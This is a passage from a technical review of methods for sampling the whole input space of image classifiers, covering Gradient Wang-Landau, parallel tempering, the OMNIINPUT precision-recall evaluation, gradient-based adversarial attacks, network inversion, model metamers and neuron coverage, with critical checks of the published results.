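The algorithm records which outputs the walk has visited too often, but step 1 still proposes changes at random, regardless of where they lead. In the four-pixel example, a random flip has a fair chance of moving the walk in any direction. But if an image has 784 black or white pixels and the walk has got down to ten white ones, only 10 of the 784 possible flips bring it closer to the all-black image. The rest lead back towards the far more numerous images that mix black and white. The problem is worse with 256 shades of grey, because each image then has 784 × 255 = 199,920 possible one-pixel changes.

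A trained network makes this harder because the images with unusual logits may need many pixels to fit together. A walk that starts in static and changes pixels at random keeps producing more static. The algorithm can keep raising $\tilde S$ for the static's logits until the walk would accept almost any move to different logits, but the random pixel changes still have to propose such a move.

### How Gibbs-with-Gradients picks a pixel

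Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021) had faced a similar problem in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, where they sampled from models of handwritten digits. Their models assign each image a probability proportional to $e^{g(x)}$ for some function $g$. A standard sampler goes through the pixels in turn and decides whether to change each one. Most of the computation is wasted, because most pixels lie in the background or the interior of a stroke, where a change would almost always be a mistake. The pixels worth trying lie along the edges of strokes, which are in different places in every image.

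One could compute the effect of every possible flip on $g$ and favour the promising ones, but that takes one run of the model per flip. Grathwohl and colleagues estimate all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how fast $g$ changes as each pixel changes. Computers already calculate such gradients to train networks. For black and white pixels, the estimated effect of flipping pixel $i$ is

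$$\tilde d_i=-(2x_i-1)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}$$

The bracket is −1 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one, so it gives the sign of the change. The sampler then picks pixel $i$ with probability

$$q(i\mid x)=\frac{e^{\tilde d_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{\tilde d_j/2}}$$

and flips it. For grey images, the same estimate covers every change of one pixel to another shade.

Favouring some pixels would bias the results, so the acceptance rule has to compensate. If $q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$, the sampler accepts with probability

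$$\min\left(1,\;e^{g(x')-g(x)}\,\frac{q(x\mid x')}{q(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

This explains the 2 in the exponents. If the estimated effects were exact, the fraction of proposal probabilities would contribute a factor of $e^{-(g(x')-g(x))}$, which cancels the first factor. Only the ratio of the two normalizing sums would remain, and it is usually close to 1 because one flip barely changes the sum. So the sampler can strongly favour good changes and still have most of them accepted. Without the 2, it would favour improvements so strongly that the reverse moves became improbable, and the rule would reject many proposals.

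Grathwohl and colleagues prove that the gradient version is at least $c$ times as efficient per step as the version with exact effects, where

$$c=e^{-\frac12 L D^2}$$

Here $D$ is the largest distance a single move covers, and $L$ measures how abruptly the gradient can change. For one Ising model, $c$ is 0.67 regardless of grid size. The bound is much weaker for a deep network whose gradient changes sharply from one image to the next, because a large $L$ makes $c$ almost zero. The sampler is still valid then, but it may be slow. In the reported implementation, each step required about 2.1 times as much computation as a step of the simplest standard sampler.

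### Gradient Wang-Landau

Gradient Wang-Landau (GWL) keeps the Wang-Landau bookkeeping and replaces the blind proposals with those of Gibbs-with-Gradients. The two fit together because the Wang-Landau weights, $e^{-\tilde S(y(x))}$, already have the form that Gibbs-with-Gradients needs, with

$$g(x)=-\tilde S\big(y(x)\big)$$

(One formula in the paper by Liu and colleagues lacks the minus sign, but their algorithm includes it.) The chain rule splits the gradient in two:

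$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}=-\frac{d\tilde S}{dz}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

The first factor comes from the record of visits and gives the direction the logit should move, away from well-visited values. The second comes from the network and shows which pixels would move it that way. Since $\tilde S$ is a histogram with jumps between its bins, Liu and colleagues draw a smooth curve through it to get a slope.

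The walk accepts a proposal with probability

$$A(x\to x')=\min\left(1,\;e^{\tilde S(z)-\tilde S(z')}\,\frac{q(x\mid x')}{q(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the logits of $x$ and $x'$. This is the Wang-Landau rule with the correction for uneven proposals. Arthur (2024), in *Exploring Network Structure with the Density of States*, uses the same general rule to count the ways of dividing a social network into groups. When proposals are equally likely in both directions, the fraction is 1 and the original rule returns.

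Liu and colleagues used 400 bins, each one logit wide, from −300 to 100. They considered the histogram flat when the visit counts of the most and least visited bins differed by less than the average count. Each iteration kept $F$ fixed and started from an image in the test set.

GWL still changes one pixel at a time. *OMNIINPUT* uses a proposal that can change many pixels in one step. It also replaces the slope of $\tilde S$ with a random number that sets how strongly to push the walk. The walk moves toward higher logits until it reaches the highest known one, then reverses direction. Liu and colleagues call these changes heuristic. The pushes no longer follow the estimated counts closely, but the walk crosses the range of logits faster.

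### Parallel tempering and histogram reweighting

GWL has to learn its weights during the run. The alternative is to fix the weights in advance and correct afterwards for their bias towards some outputs. *Model-diff* (2024), a tool for comparing language models, uses this approach, which combines two older methods from physics.

Each input gets the weight $e^{\beta y(x)}$. We choose the number $\beta$, which physicists call the inverse temperature. With $\beta=0$, all inputs count equally. A positive $\beta$ favours high logits and a negative one favours low logits. A single walk with $\beta$ far from zero tends to get stuck. *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering* (Liang, Jia and Zhou, 2025) attributes this to the gradient, which describes only the neighbourhood of the current input. The walk therefore climbs to a nearby peak in the weight, with no information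 about higher peaks across the valley.

Parallel tempering runs several walks at once, each with its own $\beta$. The walks with $\beta$ near 0 roam freely, while those with a strong $\beta$ examine the extremes. Every so often, two neighbouring walks $a$ and $b$ may swap their current inputs, with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;e^{(\beta_a-\beta_b)(z_b-z_a)}\right)$$

If walk $a$ favours high logits more strongly and $b$ has reached a higher one, the exponent is positive and they always swap. A stuck walk thus gets a new starting point from one that moves more freely. The values of $\beta$ must be close enough together for swaps to happen often. Liang and colleagues choose them with a short trial run, adjusting the spacing until every neighbouring pair should swap at about the same rate.

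Histogram reweighting then removes the bias. A walk with inverse temperature $\beta$ visits each bin in proportion to $\rho(z)e^{\beta z}$, so dividing its histogram by $e^{\beta z}$ gives $\rho(z)$, up to a constant. In the four-pixel example, setting $\beta=\ln 2$ doubles an input's weight for each white pixel. On average, every 81 visits would include 1, 8, 24, 32 and 16 to the five bins. Dividing by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 gives the true counts of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. With larger input spaces, each walk covers only part of the range, so the program joins the parts where neighbouring histograms overlap.

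Unlike in Wang-Landau, the weights never change during the run, so the standard theory of such samplers applies. But the method has trouble when $S(z)$ has a dip between two humps. Each walk spends most of its time where $S(z)+\beta z$ is largest, and no $\beta$ puts that maximum inside the dip. Wang and Landau met this problem in the ten-state Potts model, a relative of the Ising model in which each site has ten possible values. On a 200 by 200 grid at the critical temperature, the energies between the two peaks were as little as $9\times10^{-10}$ times as likely as those at the peaks. Their algorithm still moved between the peaks because its weights adapt to the shape of $S$.

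Neither method makes the problem easy. *Exploring Non-Convex Discrete Energy Landscapes* (2025) describes sampling from distributions with many separate peaks as still challenging, particularly when those distributions come from deep networks.

### Checking GWL against a full count

Liu and colleagues tested GWL directly by comparing its estimate, scaled to the same peak, with the full count of the 5 by 5 images. The two histograms matched almost exactly.

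The peak near −5 was the only one, and it was so broad that it covered almost the whole range of logits. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a peak at a logit of 0, with a smaller peak on each side for the real zeros and ones. The test images made up only a sliver of the histogram.

The match shows that the method and the code work on a small problem. But the log count of the whole 5 by 5 space is only 17.3, and a million uniform draws would reach bins whose log counts are within 14 of that. Plain sampling could therefore have counted most of the outputs in this test, whereas for an MNIST network the sampler may have to compare bins whose log counts differ by thousands.

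### The speed comparison

For full-sized digits, Liu and colleagues compared GWL with the original algorithm on a small convolutional network. In 60 million steps, which took about ten days, the original algorithm covered only the logits from −55 to −53. That many steps would be enough to try every one-pixel change of a single image 300 times. A programming mistake is unlikely to explain this narrow range, because they had first checked their version of the algorithm on a 16 by 16 Ising grid. GWL covered the logits from −55 to 18 within two iterations.

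The settings were otherwise nearly identical, so the gradient proposals probably made most of the difference. The size of the speed-up is harder to state because an iteration is a round of unspecified length, rather than a number of steps or hours. Starting GWL's iterations from test images also matters, because these images already have logits between about −20 and 12, and a walk can record those values without having to reach them from static.

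### What remains unproved

The usual proofs that a random walk gives correct results assume that its weights stay fixed. Wang-Landau changes the weights at every step, although the changes shrink along with $F$. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used the algorithm to count network weights by accuracy in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, and they cite a 2014 proof by Jacob and Ryder that the plain version converges. An alternative schedule, from Belardinelli and Pereyra's *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states*, shrinks the updates in proportion to $1/t$ late in the run, where $t$ is the time since the start. In GWL, both the acceptance rule and the proposals depend on the changing estimate, and Liu and colleagues state that they have no proof of convergence for this combination.

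Passing the flatness check does not show that the walk has found every logit the network can produce. The convolutional network's logits covered about 73 of the 400 bins. If the check included the empty bins, the histogram could never pass, because the smallest count would be 0 and the largest can never be below the average. The check must therefore skip bins without visits, so it cannot distinguish a logit that no image produces from one that the walk has not found.

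A flat histogram also does not show that the walk has seen every kind of image within a bin. Suppose 90% of the images with a logit near 10 lie in a region the walk never enters. The histogram can still be flat, and the log count would be too low by only $\ln 10$, or 2.3, which hardly matters on a scale of thousands. But the representative inputs, the images the sampler draws from that bin, would all come from the other 10%, and anyone who looked at them would get the wrong idea of what the network accepts.

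Running the sampler from several starting points, or comparing it with a different kind of sampler, would help expose such gaps. In *OMNIINPUT*, Liu and colleagues compared their representative images for a colour-photograph network with those from another sampler and saw essentially the same patterns. However, they had borrowed their many-pixel proposals from that sampler, so the two could easily miss the same regions.

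At least one of the published estimates had not converged. After several iterations on the convolutional digit network, Liu and colleagues report that images with a logit of 18 are rarer than those near −55 by a factor of $e^{5500}$. The whole input space holds only $e^{4347}$ images, so if even one image has a logit of 18, the true factor must be below $e^{4347}$. A likely cause is that the walk spent a long time among common logits before leaving them. Each step there raised $\tilde S$ for those bins while unvisited bins stayed at zero, so the gap partly reflects how long the walk was stuck. Later rounds use smaller updates and need many steps to undo such an error. High logits may well be much rarer than low ones for this network, but the estimate does not establish how much rarer.

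## What has sampling the whole input space shown about image classifiers?

The most detailed results are for the small convolutional network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, which classifies 97.8% of its test images correctly. Liu and colleagues ran GWL on it for several rounds, estimated the log count for each logit between −55 and 18, and collected sample images from across that range.

### A network that calls static a 0

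Most of the images this network can receive look like static and have a logit near −55. The sigmoid turns that into a probability of about $10^{-24}$ that the image shows a 1, so the network classifies static as a 0 with almost complete confidence. The test images of real digits have logits between −20 and 12, so the network classifies them with less confidence. The estimated log count of images falls steadily as the logit rises, without separate peaks for 0s and 1s.

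The peak at −55 does not depend on how well GWL handles rare logits. Uniform sampling finds common logits easily, so a thousand random images would be enough to check the peak. The original Wang-Landau algorithm got stuck between −55 and −53, which was in effect the same check.

Liu and colleagues then looked at the sampled images. They grouped the logits in steps of five and drew 200 images per group, making 50,000 pixel changes between one image and the next to avoid near-copies. They found no recognizable digits at strongly positive or strongly negative logits. They also report seeing none among hundreds of samples from the logit range where the test images lie.

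A sample without digits puts a limit on how common digits can be. If a share $p$ of the images in a group showed a digit, the chance of drawing $n$ independent images without one would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the usual upper limit:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

With 200 images, the limit is 1.5%, so at least 98.5% of such a group is probably unrecognizable, as long as the sampler reached every kind of image in it. The group can still contain a huge number of digits. We know it contains some, because the test images have logits in this range.

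Liu and colleagues conclude that methods that detect unfamiliar inputs by the classifier's low confidence cannot work across the input space. This is true of a filter that rejects only logits near 0. But a filter that accepted only logits between −20 and 12 would reject nearly all static, because the logits for static are far outside that range. It would accept only a tiny share of the input space, and judging by the samples, almost all of the accepted images would still be meaningless.

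### A count larger than the input space

The estimate from this run, that images with a logit of 18 are $e^{5500}$ times rarer than those near −55, is impossible. Fixing one pixel at a single shade divides the number of possible images by 256, which lowers the natural log of that number by about 5.5. Lowering it by 5,500 would require fixing 992 pixels, but the image has only 784. For images with a logit of −20, the study gives a factor of $e^{2000}$, equivalent to fixing about 361 pixels.

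The study also appeared at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. In that version's abstract, Liu and colleagues repeat that the network maps most unrecognizable images to very negative logits, but they give no ratios.

GWL's flatness check may have allowed the error because it lets the number of visits to two bins differ by almost as much as the average. If the first round adds 1 to a bin's estimated log count per visit and bins average 6,000 visits, the round can end with two bins' estimates 5,500 apart, whatever the true difference is.

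The published histogram comes from the fifth round, after only four or five halvings of the update, whereas Wang and Landau used 27. Mele and colleagues note that the size of the last update limits the accuracy of the estimate. But an update of 1/16 or 1/32 cannot by itself explain an error of more than a thousand, so most of the error probably arose in the early rounds.

The figure of $e^{2000}$ is possible, but it comes from the same unconverged run and nobody has checked it. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the logits of static cluster near −55 and that images with the logits of real digits are much rarer.

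### Does the network look at the background?

As the logit rises, more of the sampled images have a black background. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network may rely heavily on the background to classify images, and they call for more rigorous experiments. In *OMNIINPUT*, Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the network classifies images with a black background as 1s.

The samples show that an image without a digit can get a high score for 1 if enough of it is black, but they don't show how the network distinguishes real 0s from real 1s. Both digits have black backgrounds in MNIST, so the network would need more than the presence of a black background to separate them. It could use the amount of black, because a 1 usually covers less of the image than a 0.

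The network's design makes this plausible. Its filters look at small patches of the image, and it averages their outputs over the image before computing the logit. If $s$ is the score that the network gives to a patch, the logit is roughly

$$z = b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} s(\text{patch}_p)$$

where $N$ is the number of patches and $b$ is a constant. With three layers of 3 by 3 filters, each patch is only about 7 pixels wide, so the network cannot directly check whether a stroke closes into a ring. It can only add up local evidence, and empty patches may well count in favour of a 1. The formula would also explain why static has such similar logits, because an average over hundreds of random patches varies little from one image to the next.

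Liu and colleagues offered another explanation for why static counts as a 0. They measured the distance from an image of uniform noise to the digits and found that it was slightly smaller for 0s (0.3121) than for 1s (0.3236). But this difference probably has little to do with the shape of a 0. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the average squared difference between a uniformly random pixel and a pixel of brightness $v$ is

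$$\tfrac13 - v(1-v)$$

This is 1/3 for black and white pixels and smaller for greys. The reported distances are just under 1/3, as expected if they are averages of this kind. If so, the 0s are closer to noise only because they have more grey pixels, most likely along the edges of their longer strokes.

One could test the background explanation directly on real digits by brightening the background behind a 1, or thinning the strokes of a 0, and checking whether the network's label changes when people's labels don't. One could also run the network on a completely black image, which requires no sampling.

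Liu and colleagues defend their reading of the samples with three arguments. First, real digits do exist at these logits, but other images outnumber them so heavily that the network makes far more overconfident predictions than correct ones. A user who sees such a logit cannot tell which kind of image produced it, so Liu and colleagues consider the network bad. This argument is sound if the user knows nothing else about where the image came from. But a post office knows that its scanner mostly produces digits, so the same logit is much better evidence there that the image is a digit.

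They also argue that if the network used shape to reach its high accuracy, more of the samples would have shapes. This does not follow, because the sampler mostly returns whatever kind of image is most numerous at a given logit, and shapeless images could far outnumber digits even if the network responded to shape.

Their remaining argument is that the sampler cannot be at fault, because it found recognizable digits for the ResNet they had trained to generate 1s. That result rules out some programming errors, but it does not guarantee that the sampler can reach every kind of image in an ordinary classifier. The ResNet learned by generating samples during training, which tends to shape a network so that a sampler can reach the digits.

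### Precision and recall over an input space

*OMNIINPUT* turns this kind of inspection into a score. The classifier's task is to pick out 1s, and it accepts an image when the logit is at least some threshold $\lambda$. The method has four steps:

1. Run a sampler to estimate the output distribution $\rho(z)$ and collect representative inputs from each bin.
2. Have people rate each of these inputs from 0, for clearly not a 1, to 1, for clearly a 1. The average rating in a bin is $r(z)$.
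3. Combine the ratings, weighting each bin by the number of images in it.
4. Repeat the calculation for different thresholds and draw the precision-recall curve.

The two quantities are:

$$\text{precision}(\lambda)=\frac{\sum_{z\ge\lambda} r(z)\,\rho(z)}{\sum_{z\ge\lambda}\rho(z)} \qquad \text{recall}(\lambda)=\frac{\sum_{z\ge\lambda} r(z)\,\rho(z)}{N_1}$$

Here $N_1$ is the number of images in the whole input space that people would call a 1. Nobody knows this number, but it is the same for every network, so Liu and colleagues compare networks by the numerator alone. They measure overconfidence as one minus the precision at a high threshold.

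An example with invented numbers shows how the weighting works. Suppose a network has only three bins above a logit of 10, and people have rated 50 images from each.

| Logit | Images in the bin | Average rating | Precision with the threshold here | 1s accepted with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^{30}$ | 0 | 0.0005% | $5\times10^{24}$ |
| 11 | $10^{25}$ | 0.5 | 50% | $5\times10^{24}$ |
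| 12 | $10^{20}$ | 0.9 | 90% | $9\times10^{19}$ |

With a threshold of 10, precision is close to zero because the bottom bin holds almost all the accepted images. An unweighted average of the three ratings would be 47%. When the counts differ this much, precision is about equal to the rating in the most populous bin above the threshold. Large errors in $\rho(z)$ therefore have little effect on precision. If the bottom bin held $10^{40}$ images instead of $10^{30}$, precision would not change with a threshold of 11 or 12, and would still be close to zero with a threshold of 10.

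The estimate of recall is much less reliable. If one in ten thousand images in the bottom bin were a 1, a sample of 50 would almost always contain none of them, and the average rating would be 0. But the bin would contain $10^{26}$ images of a 1, 20 times as many as the other two bins together. With no 1s among 50 images, the upper limit on their share is 5.8%, so the bin could hold anywhere from none to about $6\times10^{28}$.

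Comparing recall between networks also requires accurate counts. Liu and colleagues scale each network's counts by their total, which comes almost entirely from the most common logits. An error in the gap in counts between those logits and the accepted ones therefore carries over into the recall. For the convolutional network, GWL overestimated that gap by a factor of at least $e^{1153}$.

### Six digit networks

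Liu and colleagues applied the method to six networks trained on MNIST digits. Every test accuracy the paper reports is near-perfect, but the networks' results over the input space differed greatly. The table shows five of the networks.

| Network | Accuracy on test 0s and 1s | Typical images at high logits | Result over the input space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 97.87% | No digits, black background | Almost no precision |
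| Convolutional network trained with noise | 99.33% | Hardly any digits | Almost no precision |
| Perceptron | 99.95% | 0s with black and white swapped | Relatively high precision and recall |
| ResNet trained with noise | 99.95% | 1s covered in noise | Probably the best overall |
| ResNet trained to generate 1s | Not reported | Clear 1s with little noise | Fairly good precision, low recall |

The perceptron's good result is odd because its typical images are inverted 0s, with a dark ring around a light centre, yet people gave those with a logit of 17 an average rating of 0.73 as 1s. They may have read the light centre as a thick upright stroke. The ratings fell quickly, to 0.48 at a logit of 14. At logits around −20, where Liu and colleagues describe the images as looking like 0s, people still gave an average rating of about 0.2, which makes the 0.48 weaker evidence that the network has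 learned what a 1 looks like.

Liu and colleagues conclude that adding noise to the training images generally improves precision and recall more than training a network to generate digits. Their experiments do not establish this, because for the ResNet they compared a classifier trained with noise to a network trained for a different task, and left out an ordinary ResNet because it was too hard to sample. So we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the noise.

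The designs that Liu and colleagues trained both with and without noise provide little evidence that noise helps. Noise raised the convolutional network's test accuracy by about one and a half points but left its precision over the input space close to zero. The perceptron trained with noise, the sixth network, had a test accuracy of 99.91%. Its typical images resembled those of the plain perceptron, which Liu and colleagues rank second overall. They caution that their findings apply to the particular networks they trained and do not settle which design or training method is better.

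### What recall rewards

Recall over the whole input space mostly measures how much noise a network tolerates. If people still recognize a drawing of a 1 when each of its 784 pixels varies within a band of 26 shades, about a tenth of the brightness range, then that one drawing has $26^{784}$, or about $e^{2554}$, recognizable versions. Doubling the band's width would multiply that number by $2^{784}$, or about $e^{543}$. Adding a million equally common ways of writing a 1 would multiply it by only about a million, or $e^{14}$.

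A network that recognizes one style of 1 through heavy noise can therefore have far higher recall than one that recognizes every style of handwriting but only in clean images. This may explain why the ResNet trained with noise ranked first. Liu and colleagues describe its samples as 1s with noise, and the generating ResNet's samples as more visually distinct, with less variety in the noise. They recognize that these are different kinds of diversity and suggest that future work improve both.

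This also matters for the idea that a perfect classifier and a perfect generator could be the same model. If a classifier gave high logits to every image of a 1 and to nothing else, a sampler that looked for high logits would produce only 1s, but nearly all of them would be about as noisy as they could be while people could still recognize them. To generate 1s that look like handwriting, a model also has to learn which of these images people actually write.

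### Photographs

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet to distinguish photographs of airplanes from those of automobiles in CIFAR-10. It classified 93.34% of the test images correctly. They then examined 299 bins with an average of 100 sampled images each. Some images with very high or very low logits seemed to contain shapes, but people generally could not recognize anything in them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network has almost no precision over the input space.

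The output distribution for this network had not converged, according to the caption of its histogram. The bin weights may therefore be wrong, but if nearly every image in every bin is unrecognizable, precision is close to zero however the bins are weighted. With no recognizable image among 100 samples, the upper limit on a bin's precision is 3.0%. The samples are a bigger concern than the weights, because a sampler that has missed some logits may also have missed some kinds of image.

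They also tried networks with more classes. One sorted CIFAR-10 into its ten classes with 88% accuracy, and another sorted CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, with 62% accuracy. For these networks, they counted images by the logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to one class. The logarithm is 0 when that probability is 1 and negative otherwise.

The CIFAR-10 network gave many unrecognizable images values near 0, as it did for its test images, and its precision was again zero. The CIFAR-100 results were similar. The output distribution was high near 0, unlike that of the two-class networks, so meaningless images often had the same values as real photographs.

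Part of this contrast comes from the choice of output. A logit can keep growing as a network becomes more certain, but the logarithm of a probability cannot exceed 0. If the digit network's outputs were recorded as log-probabilities, its static would also look like its real 0s. The log-probability of a 0 is about $-10^{-24}$ at a logit of −55 and about $-2\times10^{-9}$ at −20, so both would fall in the same bin next to 0. A filter that rejects unusually large logits could not separate them using this output. Raw logits would also have to be compared to establish that networks with more classes behave differently.

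### Can software replace the human labellers?

The method needs fewer labels than a normal test set. For the perceptron, Liu and colleagues varied the number of rated images per bin from 10 to 50 and found that the precision-recall curve settled at around 40 to 50. With 40 bins, that is about 2,000 ratings, compared with the 60,000 labels of the MNIST training set. They suggest this is enough because the samples in a bin follow common patterns. But a curve can also settle quickly because all the samples come from the same region, so the result does not show that the sampler has found every region.

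Three people rated the same images to check how much human judgments differ. They disagreed to varying degrees about the images from every network except the convolutional one.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an automatic score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), could replace these people. They used it to compare the sampled images with real 1s from the MNIST test set. FID runs both sets through a separate trained network and compares the resulting features. A lower score means the sets are more alike.

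| Network | Logit | Average human rating (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained with noise | 43 | 0.90 | 360 |
| ResNet trained with noise | 40 | 0.83 | 376 |
| Convolutional network | 12 | 0 | 346 |
| Convolutional network | 9 | 0 | 365 |
| Perceptron | 17 | 0.73 | 434 |
| Perceptron | −22 | 0.22 | 405 |

For the ResNet, FID and the human ratings both improve as the logit rises. But FID is badly misleading for comparisons between networks. People saw no 1s in the images with the best FID in the table, which came from the convolutional network. For the perceptron, images that look like 0s even get a better FID than those that people called 1s.

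Liu and colleagues point out that nobody has verified the network behind FID on such strange images. Using it to judge these images assumes that it works on unfamiliar inputs, which is what the method was supposed to test in other networks.

The final version of the paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. In its abstract, Liu and colleagues report checking the method on an input space small enough to list in full. They still evaluate image classifiers alongside language models, but the abstract contains no new figures for images. They describe the input space as "internet-scale data", while the 2023 preprint weighted every possible input equally.

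## What do guided search and generated test inputs find?

GWL uses a network's gradients to visit as many different logits as possible. A search for failures uses the same gradients to find an input that gets a wrong answer as quickly as possible, often within a few dozen steps. It doesn't estimate how many such inputs exist, but researchers can choose where to search, for example near real photographs or among the images an image generator can produce.

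### Following the gradient to a wrong answer

A basic adversarial attack starts from an image $x$ that the network labels correctly and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the answer wrong. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, used two such attacks to produce test images. For one of them, projected gradient descent, the objective is

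$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(h(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

where $h$ is the network, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss used in training. The attack leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise the loss:

1. Start with no change, or with a small random one.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
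3. Move each pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has moved further than $\varepsilon$ or left the brightness range, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat until the label changes or the steps run out.

The changes can be too faint to notice because they all push the output the same way. Suppose turning any one of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image from black to white shifts the logit by 0.05, upwards for some pixels and downwards for others. Changing every pixel by a tenth of the brightness range in the most damaging direction then shifts the logit by $784\times0.1\times0.05=3.9$. With random directions, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is only $\sqrt{784}\times0.1\times0.05=0.14$. The first shift is 28 times as large, so an attack can change a network's answer even when much stronger random noise does not.

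The other attack, by Carlini and Wagner, minimizes the size of the change together with a penalty for failing to fool the network. It therefore searches for the smallest change that works, whereas projected gradient descent searches for the most damaging change within a fixed limit.

### How close the wrong answers are

An adversarial example could be a rare exception, at the tip of a thin spike of misclassified inputs that happens to reach close to the original image. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, tested this by measuring the distance from one image to the decision boundary, where the network's label changes, in many directions.

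The experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. For each image, an attack searched for the smallest change that altered the label. It then searched for another change at right angles to the first, so that the second could not be a variation on it. The attack repeated this until it had found 50 changes per image, all at right angles to each other.

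The table shows how many of the 100 images changed label at different distances, calculated from the accuracies Paiton and colleagues report. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A distance of 0.25, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by about one shade out of 256.

| Distance | Ordinary network, nearest direction | Ordinary network, tenth direction | Adversarially trained network, nearest direction | Adversarially trained network, tenth direction |
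|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, even the tenth direction led to a wrong label within a distance of 0.25 for 89 of the images, which would not happen if the wrong answers occupied only thin spikes. Paiton and colleagues also took 100 random mixtures of the directions they had found for each image and measured the distance to the boundary along each mixture. This distance grew slowly and smoothly as they mixed more directions, so the wrong answers fill large connected regions around ordinary photographs.

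These averages leave out every mixture whose boundary lay beyond the allowed pixel values, up to 60% of mixtures for the ordinary network, and the missing boundaries are probably more distant. The 50 directions also span only a small part of the 3,072-dimensional input space, so a random change to the whole image puts only about $\sqrt{50/3072}$, or 13%, of its length into that part. Misclassified inputs can therefore be very close to an image and still be hard to find with random noise.

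Paiton and colleagues describe their MNIST results as largely consistent with these results, but the digits had far fewer nearby boundaries. A step of length 2 in the nearest direction changed the label of 98% of the digits, while a step of the same length in the fifth direction changed the label of about 15%. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions.

Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, moved the boundary outwards and made it flatter. It mattered more for the boundary's distance and shape than the network's design or test accuracy did. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 95.25% to 90.83%.

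The attacks on this network also produced more meaningful changes, such as wheel-like shapes on ships that the network then labelled as cars. One ship with a change of length 1.12 could pass for a car at a glance, while a horse with a change of length 1.2 was still clearly a horse. Some of the new labels at the larger distances in the table may therefore be reasonable.

### Starting from the output

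In network inversion, the researcher chooses an output, such as a confident classification as the digit 7, and solves for an image that produces it. *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) does this with a standard equation-solving algorithm that starts from a random image and uses the gradients to correct it, for at most 30 rounds.

They applied it to two vision transformers that they had tuned on MNIST, with validation accuracies of 95.7% and 99.8%. For every digit and both networks, the method produced an image that looked like noise but got a probability of at least 0.9 for that digit and at most 0.1 for any other. The images for the more accurate network looked even more random. So fooling images like those Nguyen and colleagues bred for older networks also exist for vision transformers. However, the published algorithm has no step that keeps pixel values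 between black and white, so some of these images may lie outside the input space.

A second method, which works only for simpler networks, helps to explain why such images are easy to find. It goes back through the network one layer at a time. A linear layer turns its input $x$ into $Wx+b$, where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ a list of constants. If a pattern $n$ satisfies $Wn=0$, then

$$W(x+n)+b=Wx+b$$

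so adding $n$ to the input changes nothing in the layer's output or in anything computed from it. A layer that turns 784 pixels into 10 numbers has at least 774 independent patterns of this kind. Pattichis and colleagues added random mixtures of such patterns at every layer. The resulting images still looked a little like digits for a network with one layer, but with two or six layers they looked like noise.

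A classifier has to ignore a great deal, such as the exact position of a digit or the thickness of the pen. Model metamers help to show whether it ignores the right things. They are images that look different to people but produce nearly the same activity inside a network. To make one, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, chose a natural image $x_0$ and a layer of the network. They then adjusted a noise image $x$ until the layer's outputs $a(x)$ matched those for the natural image:

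$$\min_x\;\lVert a(x)-a(x_0)\rVert^2$$

The later layers see only $a(x)$, so with a close match the network gives both images the same label.

When Feather and colleagues matched the late layers, people often could not recognize the metamers. They found the same with networks that process sound. Changes to the networks made the metamers easier to recognize but did not remove the difference between networks and people. Metamers that people found hard to recognize were usually hard for other networks too. This suggests that each network ignores some features that other networks trained for the same task rely on, so the task does not require ignoring them.

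### Coverage-guided testing

With an attack or an inversion, the tester decides in advance what to look for. Testers also want to know which parts of the system they have not tested. For ordinary software, they measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage does not help with a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same lines.

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a unit of the network that computes one number from its inputs. It counts as covered if at least one test input pushes its output, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, above a threshold $t$:

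$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{number of neurons with output above } t \text{ for at least one test input}}{\text{number of neurons}}$$

The accompanying search takes several networks trained for the same task and changes an image so that the networks classify it differently and new neurons become active. Using several networks avoids the need for human labels, because when two networks classify an image differently, at least one is wrong. The search misses mistakes that all the networks share.

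Neuron coverage varies greatly with the threshold. On sets of 100 unaltered images, Harel-Canada and colleagues measured average coverage over eight networks of 85.6% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75. This may be why *DeepXplore* reported that the 10,000 MNIST test images covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks, while *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons.

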